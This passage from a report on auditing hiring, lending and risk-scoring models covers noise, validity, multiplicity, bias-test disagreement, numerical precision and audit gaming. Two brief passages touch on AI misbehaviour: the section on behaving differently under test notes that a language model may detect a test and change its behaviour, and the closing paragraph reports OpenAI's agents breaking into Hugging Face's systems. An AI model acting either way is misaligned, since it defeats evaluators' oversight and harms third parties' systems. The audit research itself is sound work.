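| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 points | 18.3% | 3.7% to 14.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 points | 29.6% | 24.5% to 50.0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol's scores had a high intraclass correlation (0.987), yet nearly a fifth of its shortlist changed from run to run. The correlation depends on how much all the CVs differ, but a difference of a point or two between the fifth and sixth candidates can decide who makes the shortlist. Ties at the cutoff, which were more common with the two GPT-6 models, also contributed to the changes.

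An auditor who ran GPT-6 Luna only once could easily raise a false alarm about gender bias. Adding "Gender: Female" to the CVs removed 37% of the candidates from its shortlist, but adding "Gender: Male" also removed 37%, and rerunning the model on the unchanged CVs replaced almost 30%.

The last two columns of the table are not fully comparable. On a rerun, every CV's score could change, but after an edit only the edited CV was rescored. This may partly explain why GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlists changed less after an edit than on a rerun.

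The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as evidence of fairness. Ul Haq and colleagues found several statistically significant effects of gender, ethnicity or origin on JEV's scores or ranks, but none on those from either GPT-6 model. Yet the estimated increase in score from describing a candidate as female instead of male was larger in GPT-6 Luna (0.33 points, not significant) than in JEV (0.12 points, significant).

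A rough calculation shows why. If a CV's score has a standard deviation of 4.11 points between runs, the difference between the scores of two versions has a standard deviation of √2 × 4.11, or 5.8 points. Averaging over 572 CVs divides this by √572, giving a standard error of 0.24 points and a 95% margin of error of about ±0.5 points. The same calculation for JEV gives ±0.06 points. Both margins are best cases, because the effect of an edit also varies between CVs.

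GPT-6 Luna's result is therefore consistent with no effect of gender, but also with an effect of 0.8 points, more than six times JEV's. To match JEV's precision, an auditor would have to run each version about 68 times and average the scores. An employer would learn much more from the interval than from the phrase "no significant bias".

For a single applicant, noise of four points matters more than a bias of a third of a point. Over thousands of applicants, though, the noise largely averages out because it raises some scores and lowers others, while the bias shifts one group's scores in the same direction every time. JEV's biases were small, at most 0.37 points. Most of the significant ones favoured women, Black candidates or candidates from Africa, although candidates with Asian names scored 0.11 points lower than those with White names.

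The original CVs had no names, so adding any name could change a candidate's rank, and the fair comparison is between the named groups rather than with the original. Laya gives identical answers to identical inputs, but it moved candidates down by an average of 1.5 places when the researchers added a White name and by 2.0 when they added a Black one. An auditor who compared only the Black-name version with the original would report a two-place penalty, 1.5 places of which also applied to White names. JEV's highest dropout rate, 8.2%, came from the versions with White names and those with male names.

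Laya was perfectly repeatable but only about as good as guessing at telling suitable CVs from unsuitable ones, with an AUC of 0.520 on 1,759 labelled pairs of CVs and job descriptions. The other three models scored between 0.632 and 0.647, so even the best of them rated a suitable CV above an unsuitable one only about 65% of the time.

### Neutral scores from a poor judge

A model that gave every candidate the same score would have equal selection rates for every group. Webster (2025) calls this kind of result an "illusion of neutrality" in *Fairness Is Not Enough*. Webster audited 13 models on the free versions of eight AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Some platforms offered both a fast and a slow model.

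The first experiment tested for bias. Webster wrote three résumés: a highly qualified finance manager, a well-qualified HR manager, and a call-centre manager who was underqualified for a senior job in fraud prevention. Each résumé appeared with 18 names, representing Black, Hispanic and White men and women, and in a version marked "Name Redacted". The models rated each version from 1 to 100, and Webster repeated the test three times. To allow for the 18 comparisons per model, Webster required a p-value below 0.0028.

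Gemini's fast model rated the underqualified résumé 8 to 24 points lower when it had a name, and the penalty was significant for five of the six groups. Claude's fast model rated the finance résumé 3 to 6 points higher with a name. Mistral's fast model rated the HR résumé 6 points lower when the name suggested a White man. The baseline had no name, so some of these differences probably come from adding any name at all, as they did with Laya.

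Grok's fast model looked the most neutral. For the finance and HR résumés, its average score for all six groups was exactly the same as for the version without a name.

The second experiment tested whether the models could do the task. Webster submitted each nameless résumé for all three jobs and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from whether the résumé matched the job. The figure was 79% for ChatGPT's fast model and zero for Grok's. Their scores for the HR job show the difference:

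| Résumé submitted for the HR job | ChatGPT (fast) | Grok (fast) |
|---|---|---|
| HR manager | 83 | 92 |
| Call-centre manager | 61 | 92 |
| Finance manager | 24 | 89 |

Webster then wrote two résumés applying for the finance job as someone who had worked only in the service industry. One was plain, and the other was stuffed with financial terms used in silly ways, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok's fast model gave the plain résumé 15 and the stuffed one 92. Mistral's slow model gave them 10 and 89.5. The fast models from ChatGPT and Gemini rated both low.

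Grok gave almost any business résumé a score of about 90, so a name could make little difference. Its neutrality is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat candidates if it could judge them. Competence doesn't guarantee fairness, since Gemini's fast model was not misled by the keywords but applied the largest penalties based on names. Webster recommends requiring evidence of both competence and fairness before an employer uses such a tool.

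Grok's intraclass correlation of 0.083, which Webster also cites as a sign of instability, more likely reflects how similar Grok's scores were for different cases. Its repeated scores for the same nameless résumé hardly varied.

The audit also lacks a human benchmark for how much lower a finance manager should score in an HR search. Three recruiters confirmed the order of the résumés for their intended jobs, but they were not asked to rate the mismatched ones. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the audit. Auditors can still use its simplest check, which is to submit an obviously unsuitable résumé and see whether the score drops.

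An auditor can also show that a score is invalid, without knowing who would do the job well, by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the score changes. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) did this in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* with Crystal and Humantic AI, two products that infer job seekers' personalities from their résumés or LinkedIn profiles. If a person's "steadiness" score depends on the file format, it cannot be a good measure of steadiness.

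The researchers collected materials from 94 graduate students in technical fields and compared how each product ranked them before and after a change. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same. For decisions about individuals, they set the minimum correlation at 0.90, following a standard psychometrics textbook that calls 0.95 desirable. Each range below covers the personality traits.

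| Comparison | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same résumé a month later | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Same résumé in another file format | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Same résumé with a LinkedIn link added | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Résumé against LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |

The last figures for Humantic AI come from only 27 students, whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn. The tests with and without a link were about four months apart, so changes to the product or to the profiles could explain part of that difference.

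Crystal's scores were perfectly repeatable but not robust to changes in file format. Two students' steadiness scores roughly doubled when their résumés were PDFs instead of plain text, and two others' roughly halved. The median score hardly changed, so an auditor who looked only at averages would have missed these shifts.

Humantic AI could score well on a repeatability test while effectively ignoring the résumé. Once it had processed a document containing both an email address and a LinkedIn link, it returned the same personality profile whenever that address appeared, however different the new résumé was. In one case, it linked a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the student had listed as a reference.

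### A dependable score for the wrong thing

A score can be stable and accurate and still treat a group unfairly if it predicts the wrong outcome. A well-known case is a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

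The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the program predicted how much their care would cost. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. The program learned this pattern correctly and gave Black patients lower scores.

The hospital automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Both groups had the same predicted cost, so the predicted cost per condition was about a fifth lower for Black patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

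Many standard checks would have missed the problem. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the program predicted costs equally well for both groups, so a calibration test against cost would have shown little wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed even a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured quantity. Repeating the queries would not have revealed the problem either, because a fixed formula gives the same unfair answer every time.

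Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity because they could link the scores to diagnoses and laboratory results, and so compare the scores with illness as well as cost. An outsider with only the scores could not have done this. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want auditors to ask who chose the outcome a system predicts and why it stands for the institution's actual goal. Here, asking that would have been more useful than rerunning the system, however many times.

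### Equally accurate models, different answers

A model that always gives the same applicant the same answer can still be arbitrary, because training it on slightly different data might have produced an equally accurate model that gave the opposite answer. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. The applicant can't discover it by applying again, because the company uses only one of these models.

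Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured it by training 101 models on random resamples of the same records. Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of the models agree about a person. If B₁ models give one answer and B₀ give the other, out of B in total,

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

If the models split 91 to 10, self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 91 × 10)/(101 × 100), or 0.82. If they split 51 to 50, it is about 0.5, and the person's result depends almost entirely on which model the developer happened to train. Self-consistency is similar to repeatability, except that it compares results across models instead of across runs.

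On the COMPAS data, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. The results were almost identical across racial groups. On an older version of the Adult income data, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but the models disagreed more often about men than about women. This is probably because the models seldom predicted a high income for a woman. High consistency for a group can therefore result from predictions that are nearly always unfavorable.

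Cooper and colleagues suggest taking a vote among the models and making no prediction when self-consistency is below a chosen level. A level of 0.75 requires about 85% of the models to agree. On the income data, a single model had an error rate of 17%. The error rate was 8% for people on whom enough models agreed to make a prediction, and close to 40% for the rest. The method therefore identified many of the doubtful cases, but someone still has to decide them. With COMPAS, they would have to decide the cases of almost half the defendants.

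Models can also share mistakes, so *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) combines agreement among models with a test of whether each prediction stays stable when the input changes slightly. In the paper's experiments, auditing with several models instead of one left far fewer errors unchecked and sent only moderately more cases to a person.

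Cooper and colleagues also argue that much of the unfairness reported in research on standard datasets comes from studying only a few models. Individual models had very different error gaps between groups, but the gaps mostly shrank or disappeared when the researchers averaged over many models. On COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates was about two to three percentage points, compared with the 22 that ProPublica found. This doesn't refute ProPublica, because ProPublica examined the scores that courts used, while Cooper and colleagues trained their own models. A defendant is also scored by one deployed model, whose error gap matters even if other models would have had smaller ones.

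Multiplicity isn't always severe. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. They identified which of 17,542 releases were followed by a return to prison for a new crime, then searched for models almost as accurate as the best one they could find. Those models agreed far more often than they would in the theoretical worst case. All of them were simple scoring systems in which progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's estimated risk. These restrictions probably left less room for disagreement than the random forests in the COMPAS experiment had.

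Disagreement between models might also matter less when a person makes the decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this during a real admissions cycle at a selective US university. They trained one model on a single year of past decisions and another on two years. The models were similarly accurate, but when each sorted the same 19,545 applications into ten bands, they disagreed on the band for 73.2% of the applications. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

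Among applicants whose scores differed between models, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.21. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model largely didn't affect the officers' decisions. However, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, and only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score. The data are therefore consistent with both no effect and a higher score improving an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The officers also read essays and recommendations and used the score only as a rough guide. If a company automatically rejected everyone below a cutoff, the choice of model would decide the outcome for any applicant whom one model scored above the cutoff and another scored below it.

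### Whether an equal lottery is unfair

In the COMPAS experiment, the predictions were close to random for nearly a quarter of the defendants, but the randomness affected each racial group equally. Group measures cannot settle whether this is fair. Cooper and colleagues call it unfair. Lee and colleagues summarise the arguments for that view, which are that it is hard to justify a decision that depends on which of several equally defensible models an institution chose, and that the person affected bears the consequences of the choice.

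This complaint is based on a non-comparative standard, so it can be valid even if no one else fared better. An auditor who accepts only comparative standards will find nothing wrong with a lottery that gives everyone the same odds.

There is a reasonable case for some randomness. If two equally good applicants compete for one place, tossing a coin wrongs neither. The similar-treatment standard of Dwork and colleagues even requires some randomness near a cutoff. Human decision-makers are inconsistent too, so replacing a model with a tired loan officer might still leave decisions partly to chance.

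But the argument from scarcity doesn't apply everywhere. Giving one prisoner a low risk rating doesn't prevent another from getting one, so Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the equally accurate models assigns. That way, no one is rated riskier by chance. But because the policy can only lower ratings, it will miss more of the people who go on to reoffend. It also wouldn't work for a job with one opening, where using everyone's best score would raise the score needed to get the job. Singh and Castillo note that drawing lots is another option, but that the people involved often dislike it.

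The harm also depends on whether a person gets another chance. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) considers arbitrariness more serious in law and medicine, where people often face a single high-stakes decision with no equivalent alternative. A job seeker can usually apply elsewhere, but that helps little if the other employers use the same model, as some pymetrics clients did.

A lender that wants to decide borderline cases at random could do so openly, by defining which applicants are borderline and giving them all the same odds. When the randomness comes from a model's training sample or an unstable output, nobody has chosen the odds, and rejected applicants will probably take the decision as a judgement about their finances.

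## How far an outside auditor's verdict can be trusted

An audit's verdict can be arbitrary for some of the same reasons as a model's decisions. A different test, computer chip or sample of applicants might have produced a different verdict. A company that knows how the audit works may also be able to influence the result.

### Whether different bias tests agree

A company choosing between two models might pick the one with the lower bias score, which makes sense only if other reasonable tests would rank the models in the same order. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, checked this by running ten tests on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral Large. All the tests concerned gender and occupations. Some asked direct questions, as BBQ does, while others had the model describe an imaginary worker, work out whom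 a pronoun refers to, or choose between two equal job candidates. The researchers converted the results to a common scale, where positive scores follow the stereotype or favour men and negative scores favour women.

Eight of the ten tests detected bias. The other two, BBQ and BiasAsker, hardly distinguished the models because nearly all of them gave neutral answers. However, the standard for detection was low, because the researchers averaged the absolute values of the models' scores for each test, and that average will be above zero even if the scores are pure noise. The better evidence is that five of the eight showed a sizeable lean in a consistent direction.

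To see whether the tests ranked the models alike, Guey and colleagues used Kendall's W. If m tests each rank n models, the auditor adds up each model's ranks. S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, and

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Here is an invented example with three tests and three models.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
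| Model B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Model C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The average total is 6, so S is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, and W is 96/216, or 0.44. W is 1 when every test gives the same order and 0 when all the totals are equal. Random rankings from m tests give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.125 for eight tests.

The eight tests' rankings of the models agreed no better than chance (Kendall's W = 0.07, p = 0.83). The calculation covers nine models and leaves out Claude Sonnet 4, which refused to choose between job candidates. With so few models, W had to exceed 0.23 to be significant, so the study rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

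The scores of individual models show how much the choice of test can matter:

| Model | Free-text descriptions | Pronouns | Forced hiring choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +0.16 | +0.11 | −0.62 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.56 | +0.18 | −0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.63 | +0.35 | +0.06 |
| Mistral Large | +0.75 | +0.83 | 0.00 |
| Average of all models tested | +0.57 | +0.27 | −0.37 |

An employer who used only the hiring test would conclude that Mistral Large was perfectly neutral, while one who used either of the other two tests would rank it the most biased of the ten models. Most of the models favoured women when they had to choose a candidate but followed the stereotype when they wrote freely. Responses also favoured women, with a score of −0.38, on a test that made models agree or disagree with paired statements.

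### Why the rankings differ

Bias tests might rank models differently because the models are too similar for any test to separate, or because the tests measure different things. To find out which, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, to give the tests larger differences to detect. They then measured each test's reliability by splitting its items in half and checking whether both halves ranked the models alike. Reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for the free-text test and from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab, the paired-statement test. But the tests still ranked the models differently. Agreement between the rankings (W) was 0.13 across all sixteen models and 0.11 among the six weaker ones. The researchers conclude that the tests probably measure different things.

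The control is weaker evidence for this than it seems. It left out the pronoun and hiring tests, which were the two most reliable. Unreliable tests also can't agree closely even if they measure the same thing, because the expected correlation between two tests is at most √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities. BiasLab and an opinion survey had reliabilities of 0.22 and 0.13 after the new models joined, so their expected correlation was at most 0.17. The results in opposite directions are more convincing evidence, because noise would not make free text consistently follow the stereotype while forced choices favoured women.

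Part of the unreliability comes from the size of the tests, which had only 12 to 40 items each. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how many times longer a test must be to raise its reliability from r to a target t:

k = t(1 − r) / [r(1 − t)]

To reach a reliability of 0.8, the hiring test would need about 38 items instead of 12, the free-text test 248 instead of 40, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32. These projections are rough because the reliability estimates are very uncertain. Longer tests would make each ranking more stable, but they wouldn't make a hiring test and a writing test measure the same thing. An employer should therefore choose the test that most resembles how it will use the model.

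Guey and colleagues got similar results for social class, with a W of 0.10. In the hiring test, the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. For age, the rankings agreed better than chance (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but the agreement was no longer significant without the tests that barely distinguished the models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose candidates by age but were willing to choose by class. The researchers would report such refusals separately, because counting them as the least biased answers would reward a model for not responding.

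The researchers rebuilt all ten tests instead of running the original software, and they had designed two of the tests themselves. Leaving out BiasLab, one of those two, hardly changed the agreement.

### Whether the same test gives the same verdict

The same test can give different results on different computers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and chips and software round them in different ways. If the threshold for approval is 0.5, rounding that moves a score from 0.50001 to 0.49999 can turn an approval into a refusal. This can happen only when the rounding error is larger than the gap between the score and the threshold.

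Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured how often this happens. They kept the model, records, threshold and audit code fixed, and changed how the computer carried out the calculations. The tasks were predicting income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission. The models were three kinds of small statistical model and two language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters. This table shows how many of the smaller language model's 204,204 decisions differed from a high-precision reference.

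| How the model ran | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit arithmetic | 0 |
| TF32, a faster setting that rounds more coarsely | 41 on one chip, 39 on another |
| BF16, a 16-bit format | 586 |
| FP8, an 8-bit format | 3,654 |

The stored model was identical in every run, so the TF32 results show the effect of arithmetic alone. Zhang and Chu report an overlap that implies only about 22 decisions changed on both chips, so a person near the threshold could get a different answer depending on the chip. These changes were too few to alter any of the audit's verdicts under the planned tests, which did not use survey weights. But when the researchers weighted the records to represent the population, one gap moved from 0.04999 to just above the limit of 0.05.

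Companies often use lower-precision formats such as BF16 and FP8 to save memory and time. Switching formats can also round the model's weights or change the software that runs it, so the arithmetic alone may not explain the effects. In the employment task, the larger language model selected 45% of people in the reference version and 54% in the 8-bit version. The gap between men's and women's selection rates fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, below the audit's limit of five. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit version's gap was 5.4 points, so it failed too. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from selecting more people.

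Lower-precision versions of the models changed 8 of the 80 pass-fail verdicts at the planned thresholds. All 8 were among the 22 verdicts for which the 95% interval for the original result included the limit. No verdict under the four-fifths rule changed. An auditor who reports the interval with the verdict therefore already warns readers about most such changes. For comparison, retraining one of the small models with a different random seed changed 6 of its 60 verdicts.

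A company could still run the audit on whichever configuration passes and then deploy another. Zhang and Chu call this "contract shopping", after "execution contract", their term for the full specification of the arithmetic. They propose that the auditor list the acceptable configurations in advance, run each one at least twice and report the range of results. An auditor who uses a company's online interface can't verify which configuration it is running.

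### How many queries an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the gap between two groups' selection rates to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. With n applicants from each group and selection rates of p_A and p_B, the standard error of the gap is

√( [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / n )

The margin of error, m, is 1.96 times the standard error. Solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / m²

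If both rates are near 50%, n is 3.84 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 770 people from each group. Halving the margin quadruples the number, and a margin of one point would take about 19,200 people per group.

With 770 people per group and a margin of error of five points, an audit would find a true five-point gap statistically significant only about half the time. Detecting that gap four times out of five would take about 1,570 people per group. When few people are selected, even a five-point margin is too wide to be useful. For example, selection rates of 10% and 7.5% differ by only 2.5 points, but their impact ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

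Matched pairs give a more precise estimate than separate groups of the same size. If a share d of n pairs is discordant, meaning the two applications get different decisions, and the gap is g, the standard error is √[(d − g²)/n]. In the lender's audit of 1,000 pairs, 4% were discordant and the gap was two points, so the margin of error was about 1.2 points. Getting the same precision from separate applicants would take nearly 12,000 people per group. But the pairs measure only the effect of the name, not the gap between real applicants.

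Another way to save queries is active auditing, in which the auditor uses the answers so far to choose the next cases. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, use it to estimate the difference in AUC between two groups, which shows whether the model separates positive from negative cases better in one group than in the other. Their method works as follows:

1. The auditor submits a small sample that includes cases from both groups.
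2. The auditor trains two small substitute models to approximately reproduce the scores received so far. One makes the gap between the groups as large as it can, and the other makes it as small as it can. The true gap should lie between the two.
3. The auditor submits the cases on which the substitutes differ most, because those answers should narrow the range fastest.
4. The auditor repeats the last two steps until the range is narrow enough.

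The researchers compared this with stratified sampling, which draws cases at random from each group.

| Task | Target error in the AUC gap | Queries, active | Queries, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Detecting hate speech | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

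The largest saving, a factor of 41, came from a hate-speech model that the researchers had deliberately made very biased. The biographies test was more realistic because it used GPT-4.1-mini with no added bias. But the model's AUC gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who guessed zero without submitting any queries would have met the looser target.

The researchers also counted queries until the average error fell below the target, and they could calculate that error only because they knew the true gap. A real auditor would have to decide when to stop by looking at the range between the substitutes. That range contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for hate speech, but less often for biographies. The method saves queries, but it still needs a large pool of cases whose groups and correct answers are known, and training the substitutes repeatedly takes considerable computing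 power.

Companies may object to audits that build a close copy of their model. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) try to avoid copying the model by learning only how its answers compare across groups. Their method also identifies the kinds of cases where the gap between groups is largest, which a single average would hide.

### Withholding data

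All these calculations assume that the company is not trying to influence the result. Its simplest way to do so is to limit the data. New York's Local Law 144 normally requires auditors to use historical data, and the city's rules require enough of it for a "statistically significant" audit. But as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, the rules don't specify whether the audit should presume that the company complies. They also allow some historical data, such as particular periods, to be excluded as long as the published summary discloses it.

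If the audit presumes compliance, a company benefits from providing little data, because a small sample will rarely prove a violation. The paper suggests that regulators could instead require the company to show that its gap is below a stated limit. A small sample would then count against the company. If two groups had equal selection rates near 50%, data on 770 people per group would rule out a gap above about five points, while data on 40 per group would rule out only gaps above about 22 points. Auditors can also choose the dates themselves, draw the sample from the complete records and list everything they left out.

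### Choosing a favourable model

A company can also exploit the fact that equally accurate models give different answers. If an applicant challenges a refusal, for example, the company could search for a model that also refuses her and present it as the basis for the decision. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested how often such a search would succeed. For each dataset, they trained thousands of models, kept those whose Brier scores were within 1% of a reference model's, and checked for each person whether at least one of these models reversed the decision.

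The researchers found a model that would reverse the decision for 38% of defendants in the COMPAS data, 49% of applicants in the German Credit data and 5% of people in the Adult data. Different people required different models, so a company couldn't reverse all these decisions at once. Requiring the models to do well on other measures too, including the impact ratio, lowered the figures to 23%, 35% and 3%.

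A company could also edit a trained model directly. Chou and colleagues showed that this could reverse the model's decision about almost any one person while leaving its measured accuracy nearly unchanged. This table shows when an auditor could detect each practice, assuming the company withholds information but doesn't invent it. Each row includes everything in the rows above.

| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Model chosen from many |
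|---|---|---|
| Documents and past outputs | Not detected | Not detected |
| Query access | Not detected | Not detected |
| Training data and code | Detected | Not detected |
| A plan registered before training | Detected | Detected |

An auditor can't tell from the training data and code whether a company chose its model from many, because the company really did train the model with that data and code. The auditor would also have to know about the models the company discarded. Chou and colleagues therefore recommend that companies register their plan for choosing a model before a one-off analysis, such as evidence for a court case. For systems that change often, they recommend keeping dated versions, so that an auditor can judge a disputed decision using the model that made it. They reviewed 54 laws, guidelines and standards, and found that none of the fields these documents cover requires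 a registered plan.

A company can legitimately choose the fairer of two equally accurate models, and regulators may want it to. But reporting only the best of many test results can make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose a company has 20 models that all have a true gap of five points, and tests each on a separate sample of 770 people per group. By chance, the smallest measured gap will be about 0.2 points on average. An auditor can correct for this by testing the chosen model on data the company hasn't seen.

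### Behaving differently under test

A company might give the auditor one model and its customers another. It might also learn which cases the auditor uses and correct the model's answers only for those, a risk that Casper and colleagues describe. A language model may also detect a test and change its behaviour without the company's help.

Auditors can make it harder for a company to treat their test cases differently by keeping the cases secret, making them realistic and submitting them through ordinary customer accounts at unpredictable times. They can also resubmit some real past applications and check whether the answers match the original decisions. An occasional mismatch could be due to run-to-run variation, but a consistent difference would suggest that the auditor is not testing the system that made the decisions.

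Ajarra and Basu consider a company that alters some of its answers when the auditor's estimate of the gap would embarrass it. They prove that the auditor can still estimate the gap, using more queries, if the chance of altering any one comparison is below one half. The guarantee doesn't cover a company that always directs auditors to a fairer model. No method based only on the answers could detect this, because they would all come from a real model and be consistent with each other. To detect it, the auditor would need evidence of what customers received.

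### What more access adds

Besides query and internal access, auditors can ask for the training data or for records of how the company uses the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to these records, which include logs, the instructions given to the model and the system's configuration, but not the model's weights. Casper and colleagues use the same term for partial access to a model's internals, so readers can't tell from the label alone what an auditor saw.

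| Access | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Query | How the system answers the auditor's cases | Rare failures, causes, and whether customers get the same system |
| Internal | What information the model holds, and which parts affect its output | How the company uses that output |
| Training data | Missing groups, or a poor choice of outcome to predict | How the finished model behaves |
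| Deployment | Actual decisions, separately for each job or product | Why the model gave a particular score |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors need at least query access. It points out that training data can't show how the finished system behaves, since the same data can produce many different models. Query access also reveals few trade secrets, and auditors can use the same test on any model, even before its release. For a law such as New York's, which concerns outcomes, the paper suggests that query access may be enough if the auditor knows what the applicants are like. It accepts that other audits will need more, especially those that examine a developer's intentions. In one of its examples, Facebook gave emotional reactions five times the weight of "likes" when ranking posts, which helped to spread angry and misleading content. An auditor who had seen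 how Facebook trained the system might have questioned that choice earlier.

The results of query audits are guaranteed to match how an AI system behaves in practice only if the company gives the auditor and its customers the same model, running in the same way. The paper therefore goes too far in saying that the match is guaranteed.

Casper and colleagues argue that no auditor can try every input. If an auditor submits 3,000 randomly chosen cases and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that handled a million applications would fail about 1,000 times. Random queries are even less likely to find a failure that occurs only after one unusual phrase. An auditor who can only submit inputs and see outputs also can't test a model separately from the filters around it, trace a problem to its cause, or verify a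 company's explanation of a single decision.

Internal access helps with some of these problems. Auditors can use a model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, which is much more efficient than guessing. Casper and colleagues also suggest that if a classifier can't detect a user's politics from a model's activations, this is strong evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to them. That seems optimistic, because a simple classifier can miss information that is there. And even if it did detect the user's politics, that wouldn't show that the model adapts its answers to them, as the mortgage study showed for race.

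The value of extra access also depends on what the auditor wants to know. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* tested this by training simulated auditors with different amounts of access, data and computing power. When the auditors estimated the gap in average predictions between two groups, more data and computing power helped more than deeper access, which makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. In a second experiment, where the developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input, access to the model's early layers helped most. The classifiers in both experiments were small, and the researchers could train their auditors on many models with known answers, which real auditors rarely have.

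For an audit of lending or hiring, access to deployment records would probably add more than access to the model's weights. The records show whom the company approved, what threshold it used and how often staff overruled the system. They also let the auditor check each job separately rather than rely on a pooled average, and confirm that the version being tested is the one customers get. Weights matter more if the auditor suspects a hidden failure or needs to find the cause of a known one.

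Companies worry that giving auditors deeper access could leak their models or their customers' data. Casper and colleagues respond that auditors could work at the company's offices, or run their analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. Financial auditors already handle confidential information under contracts and professional rules.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers of the most advanced systems still decide what outsiders can see, and often let them only query the system. Sometimes outsiders can't even query it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* recounts that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could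 remove any non-public information from their report.
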